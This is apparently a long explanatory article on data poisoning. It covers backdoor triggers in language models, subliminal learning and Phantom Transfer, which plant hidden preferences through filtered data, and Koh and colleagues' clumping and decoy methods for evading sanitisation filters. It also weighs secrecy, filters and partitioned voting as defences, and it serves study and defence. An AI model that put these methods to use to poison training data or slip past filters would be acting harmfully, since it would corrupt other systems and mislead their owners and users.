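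"Near-constant" leaves room for some growth. The experiments show only that the required number of poisoned documents lies between 100 and 250 at each model size, so it could have grown up to 2.5-fold while the data grew about twentyfold. If it kept rising at that rate, a further hundredfold increase in data would roughly quadruple it. The true growth is probably slower, since the backdoor appeared at similar stages of training in all the models. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, so any figure for larger models is an extrapolation.

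The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. The researchers continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on data that included documents that switched from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned documents used in training largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Packing many of them into one batch made them less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate training steps.

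They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples were needed. The result was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. As in the tests on Google's image service, the model was the only thing they didn't know.

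These are simple behaviours with a distinctive trigger, and more complex behaviours may need more examples. The result also doesn't carry over to every kind of poisoning. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, the convex polytope attack almost stopped working on a larger dataset, even though the number of poisoned examples grew in proportion.

After this first stage, chatbot developers train their models further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage survives this later training. In their Pythia tests, at least 1,700 further steps on clean text weakened the backdoor, by an amount that depended on how they had inserted it. They cite a 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues in which gibberish backdoors survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues consider the evidence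 inconclusive, and say they have not demonstrated a complete attack on a realistic model.

### Traits that pass through numbers

A poisoned document full of random tokens looks odd to anyone who reads it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which training data changes a model without showing any sign of the change.

A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continues lists of random numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. A "student" starts from the same model as the teacher, and they fine-tune it on the remaining lists, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

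The effect can be large. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on 25,800 number lists generated by a teacher model that favoured cats. A student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter (a set of added weights) named the cat in 87 per cent of its answers, compared with 3 per cent for a student whose weights were all free to change.

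Abilities can pass in the same way, through ordinary text instead of numbers. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports an experiment in which a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student was then trained on those answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for the teacher.

Subliminal learning depends on the model, even though the attacker never inspects its weights. Cloud and colleagues found that it mostly requires teacher and student to share a starting model. When they trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared. An attacker would therefore need to know which model the owner will fine-tune and be able to prompt it, which is much less than having the weights. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, closed models that any customer can prompt.

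An experiment on small networks suggests why the starting weights matter. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher network to recognise handwritten digits, leaving three extra outputs untrained. They then trained a student with the same starting weights only to copy those three outputs on images of pure noise. The student learned to classify digits without ever seeing a digit or a label. The extra outputs are computed from the same inner layers as the digit predictions, so copying them presumably pulls the student's inner layers towards the teacher's. In a network with different starting weights, the same outputs would correspond to different inner layers.

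*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation for language models. An instruction such as "You love owls" acts roughly like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal features. Across ten traits, a model's own vector helped predict the text that model had written under the instruction more reliably than another model's vector did.

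Other groups have reproduced subliminal learning, but disagree about when it occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the standing instruction at the start of a conversation changed after training. In one test, a student named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time with the instruction from training and 12.9 per cent without it, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, also call the effect fragile, because rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed it.

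Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute the claim that the effect depends on LoRA. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for adapters of every size, although small adapters need a higher one. With a suitable rate for each size, the smallest adapters transferred the preference best. Training all the weights also transferred it, given 500,000 number lists. The effect is more robust than it had seemed, but an outsider who doesn't know how the owner will train can't tell how much data the attack will need.

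The same researchers found weak transfer between unrelated models. They trained a Llama student on a million number lists from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats. The student named the cat in a few per cent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data did so in 57 to 80 per cent. Each setting had only one run, though smaller runs showed the same gap.

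### Phantom Transfer

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a related attack that does work across model families. They replaced the number lists with short answers to ordinary instructions. The teacher, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, had to answer concisely and with a positive feeling towards a chosen subject: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers then removed answers that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the subject, and any in which another model detected the slightest sympathy for it. The remaining answers looked plain and brief, such as a temperature conversion.

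They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B on these answers and asked each model 50 versions of "Name your favourite…". The preference transferred in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and subject. One exception was GPT-4.1, which failed to produce effective data in favour of Stalin, possibly because it resisted the role. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the hidden preference almost never named the subject.

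Tests on three more students, all trained on 20,000 answers from Gemma-3-12B, show how much the strength varies:

| Student | Named Reagan | Named Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

The matching students trained on clean data scored zero in every case. The Gemma student, which is from the same model family as the teacher, was the least affected by the Reagan data. So an attacker doesn't need to know the student model, but can't count on a particular result.

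The attack requires far more write access to the training data than the gibberish backdoor. Unless stated otherwise, every example in the training set was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean answers, success depended on the share of poisons, not their number. 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite. One likely reason is that clean documents rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they don't teach the model anything that conflicts with it. A general preference has no trigger, so each clean answer may pull the model back towards its usual behaviour.

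Draganov and colleagues also built a version with a trigger, in which mentioning Reagan made the student favour Catholicism. Half of its 50,000 training examples were poisoned. An outsider who adds a few pages to a web crawl does not have this much influence over a fine-tuning set, but a company that sells ready-made training data might.

Phantom Transfer probably works across model families because the answers still carry faint traces of their subject. Different models learn similar associations from human writing, so a student model can pick up these traces in the wording without sharing the teacher's weights. An earlier write-up of the method, *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, says the attack "isn't strictly subliminal" because of these traces. It also reports that the attack sometimes misses its target, as when data favouring Stalin produced a model that preferred Lenin.

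Feng, Springer and colleagues found such hints in the published Catholicism data. About one answer in 200 contained a word like "grace" or "reverence". They used a newer model as a stricter filter, and it rejected about half of a sample of those answers and 2 per cent of the others. In a single run with the smallest adapter, students trained on new data that had passed this filter named Catholicism about half as often. The visible hints may therefore account for much of the effect, but some of it remained after filtering.

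That work is also a partial replication. Feng, Springer and colleagues trained their own students on the published data, and the preference transferred, again more strongly with small adapters than when all the weights could change. But their students for this attack were all Gemma models, so most of the evidence for transfer between model families still comes from the original researchers. Both groups mostly measured simple preferences, which may pass between models more easily than complex behaviour.

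### Manipulation of live systems

People without access to the model have tried to poison systems in everyday use. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote that groups of spammers regularly reported large amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers didn't need the filter's weights, because Gmail let users supply labels. Bursztein described these only as attempts, so his account doesn't show that the filter got worse.

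Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, is a better-known case but a less clear one. Microsoft withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages, and blamed a coordinated attack. But users could tell Tay to repeat their words, and a repeated phrase is not evidence that the model learned anything, so it is uncertain how much of Tay's behaviour was due to poisoning.

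Many chatbots now search the web while answering and give the model the pages they find along with the user's question. A false page can change an answer this way without entering any training set. The effect can begin as soon as the search finds the page, and a single page may be enough. The effect normally ends when the chatbot's owner blocks the page, because the model's weights have not changed. A backdoor learned in training stays in the weights after the poisoned page is gone.

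Reports about chatbots that repeat propaganda often leave open which of these happened. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Some answers cited the network's articles, which suggests that the chatbots had found them by searching. NewsGuard chose its questions to match the network's claims, so the figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see those claims. It also doesn't show that anyone had altered the models.

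## Whether secrecy works as a defence

Keeping a model secret does not stop attackers who never use it, such as those who add a trigger to the training data and rely on the model to learn it. Secrecy does hinder attackers who fit their poisons to a particular network's features. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, one such attack, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded 85 per cent of the time with the victim's feature extractor and 8.5 per cent without it. Cryptographers have debated the use of secrecy as a defence since the nineteenth century, and they usually advise relying only on secrets that are easy to change. That advice is relevant to owners who might conclude from these figures that a private extractor is enough protection.

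### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs (1883), in *La cryptographie militaire*, set out six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders could use among themselves for years. One, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without doing harm. Another is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key, the small piece of information they share, without written notes and change it whenever they like.

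Kerckhoffs explained that by "secret" he meant the material part of a system, such as its tables, code books and machines, rather than the key. His objection was practical, because if many officers carry a code book, the enemy may capture one in any engagement. He wanted the army to accept only a method that it could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries were free to copy.

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), Claude Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system but not the key. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* contrasts both men's rules with "security through obscurity" and counts them among the main design principles of modern cryptosystems.

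Kerckhoffs considered a changeable key essential, but warned that an army could not count on changing keys in the middle of a long campaign. He accepted that many ingenious schemes would do for a few people exchanging letters for a short time, and meant his strict requirements for systems that many people use indefinitely. A model that stays in service for years, while its engineers, contractors and customers each learn something about it, is closer to the army's case.

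### What could serve as a key

Few secrets in a learning system have all the properties of a good cipher key. Such a key is small enough to guard, easy to replace, and chosen at random from so many possibilities that nobody can guess it. Researchers can also test the cipher by giving an attacker everything except the key.

| Possible secret | Drawn at random from many options? | What replacing it takes | How known attacks do without it |
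|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | no, owners choose among a few successful designs | a new training run | worse, by an amount that depends on the attack |
| Identity of a public base network | no, the list of candidates is short | a new last layer | much worse, unless the attacker covers the list |
| Weights of a private extractor | partly, because training starts from random values | training the extractor and last layer again | much worse with a single substitute |
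| Random seed | yes | a new training run | often nearly as well |
| Hidden features | usually not, since the owner wants the informative ones | a new training run, and other features that work as well | much worse |

The architecture fails the test because it is neither random nor easy to replace. A defender can easily switch to another public base network, but there are only a few dozen to choose from. An attacker can identify the network through queries or make poisoned data using several candidates at once.

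The random seed is the number from which training software derives its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Keeping it secret doesn't stop every attack, because some attacks don't need it. Gradient matching, for example, often works on models that started from different random weights. The seed matters more when it determines a private extractor that the attacker is trying to imitate, but then the owner can't change the seed without retraining the extractor.

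Hiding features from the attacker cut the StingRay attack's success rate against a malware detector from 50 per cent to 12 per cent or less, so it clearly gives some protection. The detector's owner could make the hidden features more like a cryptographic key by choosing a random subset from a large pool of useful features and changing it at each retraining. But a detector that leaves out useful features may miss more malware, and an attacker may still guess several of the features it uses.

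The randomised Wikipedia snapshots that Carlini and colleagues proposed come closer to using a real key. The secret is the order in which the software copies the articles. The operator can draw a new order for each snapshot, and an old order is worthless once copying ends. Carlini and colleagues could also estimate the benefit. However, this key protects only the collection of data, not the model.

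Cryptographers can work out how many keys an attacker would have to try against a well-designed cipher. Researchers can't make a similar calculation even for the best candidates for secrecy, a hidden extractor or seed. They can only report how often known attacks succeed without the secret, and a better attack may need it less.

### The case against relying on secrecy

Model weights can leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did, and a leaked model is expensive to replace. An army can change a cipher key overnight, but the owner of a leaked extractor has to train a new one or keep using one that attackers can copy. The risk of a leak depends on who owns the model. Few people may want the weights of a small company's scanner, but many would want those of a widely used base model.

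A leaked model does less harm than a leaked encryption key in one respect. An enemy who obtains a key can read old messages that they have recorded, but a poisoner who obtains the weights can't improve poisons already in the training set, only those aimed at data the owner has yet to collect. An owner who discovers the leak in time can change the extractor before retraining, but one who doesn't will keep collecting data on the false assumption that the extractor is still secret.

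Attackers who don't know the model may also be able to use substitute models. With several substitutes and hundreds of poisons, feature collision worked almost as well on unknown extractors as on known ones, but with fewer poisons it usually failed. How much secrecy helps therefore depends partly on how many poisons an attacker can place, and keeping the model private doesn't limit that number.

The hardest objection to answer is that owners can't measure what an attacker knows. An owner can simulate an attacker who lacks the extractor, but can't check that a real attacker lacks it. Owners may also be wrong about what is secret. Grosse and colleagues' survey suggests that some who consider their model closed may have built it on a public one. A year without incident is also weak evidence that secrecy works, because an owner would see the same thing if nobody had attacked.

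Finally, outsiders can't test a design they can't see. Keeping a flawed filter private doesn't fix the flaw, and it leaves fewer people able to report it. This is a good reason to publish a defence and the training method, but a weaker reason to publish the weights of a working model. An owner can describe the method in full, let researchers attack copies trained the same way, and keep the working weights private.

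### What secrecy adds as one layer

Secrecy makes an attack harder, even when it doesn't stop it. Without the extractor, an attacker has to find suitable data for substitute extractors and may need to place more poisons, each of which a labeller or filter might catch. A private extractor is therefore more useful to an owner who also checks the data.

Secrecy also denies the attacker feedback. In Suciu and colleagues' tests, a malware author who lacked some of the features greatly overestimated the chance of success. With access to the real detector, this attacker could have found out that the poisons were too weak and made more. Without access, an attacker finds out only by carrying out the attack, and may not get a second try.

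Some security companies already hide the features their malware detectors use, which is reasonable as long as the detectors have other protection. If the hidden features become known, the attacker's success rate returns to what it was without the secret. The same would happen to an owner whose only defence was a private extractor. After a leak, the only protection left comes from defences that work even when the attacker knows about them.

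### Testing a defence against attackers who know it

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to defeat it. A defence may stop older attacks only because they were designed for undefended models, so researchers test defences against adaptive attackers.

The best-known precedent comes from evasion. Several defences seemed to make models robust but only made them harder to attack in the usual way, because an attacker could not easily compute useful gradients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes three ways of doing this: adding steps for which no correct gradient exists, making the network or its inputs random, and repeating the computation so often that the gradient vanishes or explodes. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed a technique against each. One technique, as Peri and colleagues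 explain, replaces a step that has no gradient with a similar one that does. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner circumvented seven of the nine defences they examined, all of which a leading conference had accepted that year.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021), in *Stronger data poisoning attacks break data sanitization defenses*, ran the same kind of test on poisoning. Data sanitisation means removing suspicious examples before training. They tested five filters:

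| Filter | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Distance | examples far from the average of their class |
| Slab | examples far from that average along the line that joins the averages of the two classes |
| Loss | examples that fit badly with a model trained on all the data |
| Singular-value decomposition | examples that don't follow the main patterns of variation in the data |
| Nearest neighbours | examples whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away |

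The filters stopped every existing attack the researchers tried, but none of those attacks took the filters into account. The researchers then used two main ideas to design three attacks that did.

One idea was to put the poisons close together. Suppose a single poison lies 10 units from all the clean data. Its fifth-nearest neighbour is at least 10 units away, so the nearest-neighbour filter removes it. If the attacker puts six poisons in the same place, the fifth-nearest neighbour of each is another poison at distance zero, and the filter keeps them all. Clumping needn't weaken the attack. The researchers proved that, for the common two-class linear classifiers they analysed, two distinct points, one for each class, can achieve whatever a more varied set of poisons could. The attacker can add a little noise so that the copies aren't identical.

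Clumping poisons together doesn't get them past the distance filter, because a small group of poisons hardly moves the average of a class. For this filter and the slab filter, the attackers instead searched for the most harmful poisons within the cut-off.

The loss filter is harder to anticipate because it depends on the model the owner ends up with. Two of the attacks therefore begin by choosing "decoy parameters", the weights of a model that does badly on the test data but fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for poisons that pull training towards the decoy and that the decoy fits well. If the attack works, the owner's model ends up near the decoy, and its loss on the poisons looks normal.

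On the Enron collection of emails, the attackers added 3 per cent to the training set, or about 124 emails. The owner discarded the most suspicious 5 per cent of each class, which is more than the attackers had added. Even with the most effective of the five filters, the spam detector's error rate rose from 3 to 24 per cent. On a collection of film reviews, it rose from 12 to 29 per cent. Clumping the poisons and including the decoy were both necessary. When the researchers stopped clumping the poisons in one attack, the loss and singular-value filters kept the error on Enron to about 11 per cent. When they left the decoy out of another, the loss filter kept it to 10 per cent.

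These attackers knew the clean training set, the test set and the training procedure, including the strength of regularisation. They did not know which of the five filters the owner would use, so they designed each attack to pass all five. Koh and colleagues assume this much knowledge because, they argue, a defence should withstand even attackers who have it.

They also tested attackers who knew less. The three attacks raised the error to between 10.9 and 19 per cent without the test set, and to between 18.3 and 23.7 per cent with it. When the owner used a different loss function or trained for only a single pass, four of the filters still failed, but the loss filter greatly reduced the damage because it judges each example by the model the owner actually trains, which the attackers could no longer predict as well. Keeping a training setting private therefore helped here, but only together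 with a filter that made use of it. The researchers advise attackers to allow for what they don't know by choosing poisons that the decoy fits with a wide margin.

These experiments used linear classifiers, and the attackers could choose the labels of their poisons and wanted only to raise the overall error. The attacks also did less damage on two image datasets. Koh and colleagues leave open whether the attacks would work on neural networks, where a poison that succeeds with one random seed might fail with another. They also doubt that better detectors alone would be enough, because even a detector with an exact model of natural data could not always stop an attacker from skewing the data with examples that each look natural.

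The owner of a dataset does have one advantage over the defender of a finished model. Someone who attacks a finished model chooses their input after the defence is in place, but a poisoner usually has to place the poisons while the owner can still choose a new filter, seed or extractor for training. Even an attacker who knows every method the owner might use can't know a random choice the owner hasn't made yet.

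### Tracing and checking the data

Some defences, such as checking hashes, need no secret. But a matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the maintainer listed it, not that it was harmless then. Hash checks also don't help when customers or airline passengers supply new data.

In those cases, records of where the data came from can let an owner limit how much any one source contributes and, after an attack, remove everything that came from the attacker. Koh and colleagues describe an older method that uses the time at which each example arrived, based on the assumption that an attack will fill only a short part of a long record. A patient attacker who knew this could spread the poisons out over time.

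Other methods compare new data with a trusted set that people have checked by hand, but these checks can miss poisoned data. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected the results of 16 attacks and missed more than 86 per cent of the poisons that had altered features but correct labels. The same study found that five defences of this kind failed when less than 1 per cent of the trusted set was poisoned. An attacker who knows that a company trusts scans from a particular airport would know to target those scans first.

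### Comparing each example with its neighbours

The deep k-NN filter, which compares each image's label with those of its k nearest neighbours in feature space, caught nearly all the feature-collision poisons. Peri and colleagues also tested it on the convex polytope attack, with five poisons among 500 images and eight victim architectures. It removed all 510 poisons and stopped every attack, but also removed 4.3 per cent of the clean images. A filter based on distance from the class average caught 509 of these poisons, but only 395 of the 800 made by feature collision.

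The choice of k matters because a filter with a small k can miss poisons that lie close together. If five poisons surround a target and k is 3, a poison's nearest neighbours may all be other poisons with the same label, so the filter keeps it. If k is 11, at most four of the neighbours are poisons, and the target's own class outvotes them. The owner doesn't know how many poisons there are, but only has to choose a k more than twice that number. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to one to two times the number of images in the largest class. When the target's class had fewer than about 70 per cent as many images as the others, the filter became less reliable, but duplicating that class's images restored its reliability.

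Knowing the filter's rule doesn't automatically let an attacker defeat it. In a dataset with 50 images per class and k set to 50, the poisons would need to fill about half of each other's neighbourhoods to get past it, which takes roughly 25 poisons, far more than the five used in the test. An attacker could instead avoid clustering poisons around the target, as gradient matching does. The researchers acknowledge that the filter may work less well against such attacks, and they did not test attackers who tried to evade it.

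In October 2026, Han and colleagues compared Deep k-NN with newer filters. The table gives their results for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10 at the tightest pixel limit, with 500 poisons among 50,000 images and an attacker who knew the extractor. EPIC drops examples whose gradients differ from the others'. Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean, and Han and colleagues used it to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked. SAGE, their own method, compares each image with a few that an expert has already judged clean or poisoned.

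| Filter | Images removed | Poisons among them | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 94.6% |
| Deep k-NN | 252 | 65 | 20% | 94.7% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 70 | 25% | 91.6% |
| EPIC | 9,243 | 448 | 10% | 94.7% |
| SAGE | 847 | 500 | 0% | 93.7% |

Deep k-NN found only about an eighth of the poisons, compared with 99 per cent in the original tests, yet the attack's success rate fell by 80 percentage points. The attack apparently relies heavily on some of its poisons. Each setting had only 20 trials, so a single success changes the rate by 5 percentage points.

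The results for gradient matching are harder to interpret. At a looser pixel limit, Deep k-NN removed 39 of 500 poisons, and the attack's success fell from 95 to 10 per cent. Accuracy also fell, from 94.9 to 90.1 per cent, although the filter had removed only about 225 images in total. Removing so few images should hardly affect accuracy, so the filtered and unfiltered models probably differed in some other way, which may also explain part of the fall in attack success.

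Of these filters, SAGE is the most relevant to secrecy. Its reference set is closer to a key than anything in the earlier table, because an attacker can know the whole method without knowing which images the owner will use. By default the set contains 22 images: two clean ones from each class and two poisons. The owner can choose them after the attacker has placed the poisons, and can replace them by inspecting other images.

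But nobody has shown how much keeping the reference set secret helps the defence. Han and colleagues make no claim about attackers who know the set, and they did not test any adaptive attacks. They point out that an attacker could undermine the method by making the poisons less like one another, even if the reference set stayed secret.

The two known poisons may also be hard to find. If 1 per cent of the data is poisoned, an inspector would need to examine about 200 random images to find two poisons if they recognised every one, and about 1,400 if they missed 86 per cent.

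SAGE was less effective against backdoors. It reduced one backdoor's success rate from 94 to 46 per cent and another's from 91 to 13 per cent. Text filters can also fail, as the Phantom Transfer data still worked after filtering.

### Voting among separately trained models

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a different defence, which doesn't require the owner to recognise any poison. The owner divides the training data into many groups, trains a separate model on each, and gives each new input the class that gets the most votes from the models. A fixed rule assigns each example to a group based on that example alone, so adding or removing one example affects only one group and can change at most one model's vote.

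Suppose 250 models vote on a bag, as in a classifier with several classes. The winning class gets 150 votes, the runner-up gets 61, and the other 39 votes go elsewhere. The worst thing an inserted example can do is move one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap of 89 by two. After 44 such changes the count is 106 to 105, and the answer is the same. A 45th would make it 105 to 106. In general, if the winner has v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂, the number of insertions or removals that can't change the answer is

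⌊(v₁ − v₂) / 2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. If the gap is an even number, the last change produces a tie, and the rule for breaking ties decides whether it counts.

Altering an image has the same effect as removing one example and inserting another, possibly in a different group. The guarantee for 44 insertions or removals therefore covers 22 alterations.

This holds against an attacker who knows the data, the architecture, the rule for forming groups and even the random seeds, because the calculation assumes that every poison succeeds completely. Keeping the groups secret would add little protection, since an attacker who scattered 44 poisons at random over 250 groups would still reach about 40 groups.

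Koh and colleagues were doubtful about training several models on different parts of the data, because such methods generally assume that poisoned examples fit badly with the rest. Having the models vote avoids this assumption, because each poisoned example can influence only one model, even if it looks normal.

Splitting the data lowers accuracy because, with 250 groups, each model learns from only 0.4 per cent of it. For CIFAR-10 that is 200 images, or about 20 per class, which is very little for a network that has to learn all its layers. Using fewer groups gives each model more data but weakens the guarantee. With 50 models, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to withstand at most about 25 changes. The owner also has to run every input through all the models. Starting them all from the same trusted, frozen extractor would presumably reduce the loss of accuracy, since only the last layers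 would have to learn from the small groups.

On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, the method guaranteed the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions. On CIFAR-10, it guaranteed them for at least half against nine insertions, or about 0.02 per cent of the training set. The tests of gradient matching on CIFAR-10 used 500 poisons, far more than the guarantee covers, so the calculation can't rule out that such an attack would succeed against the vote.

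Levine and Feizi also describe a version for attackers who can change only labels. Each model can then learn from all the images, though it uses the labels of only one group. This version offers no guarantee against clean-label poisons, which leave the labels unchanged.

All these guarantees are stated in numbers of examples, so they are useful only if the owner can limit how many an attacker contributes. The owner could instead group examples by source. If every image from one website goes to the same group, an attacker who controls that website can change only one vote, however many images they upload. The owner would need reliable records of where each image came from, and an attacker who set up many websites could still change many votes.

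### Judging a claim that a secret protects a model

Suppose the luggage-scanner company uses a frozen public extractor and says that it is safe because outsiders don't know which one. The company, or anyone reviewing its claim, can check this in five steps:

1. **Name the secret exactly.** Here it is the identity of the network. The weights are public, so "our model is private" would be misleading.
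2. **List who holds it.** Engineers, former employees, contractors and suppliers may all know, and a research paper or job advertisement may mention it.
3. **Work out how an outsider could infer it.** If outsiders can submit images and see the label, they may be able to identify the network through queries. If they can't, they may still guess it from a short list of popular networks.
4. **Measure how quickly the company could replace it.** Training a new last layer on another public network may take only hours. The company should try this and check the accuracy, but it also needs some way of finding out that the secret has leaked.
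5. **Measure attack success with and without it.** The company should attack its own scanner with the extractor known, then with it hidden, using several substitutes and as many poisons as an outsider could plausibly place. Both tests should include the company's filters, and the attacker should know about them.

If the attack usually works when the attacker knows the extractor and rarely works otherwise, secrecy protects the scanner, but the scanner has little other protection. The company should judge whether the scanner is safe enough to use by the higher success rate, because attacks would succeed at that rate after a leak, and the company might not know the leak had happened.
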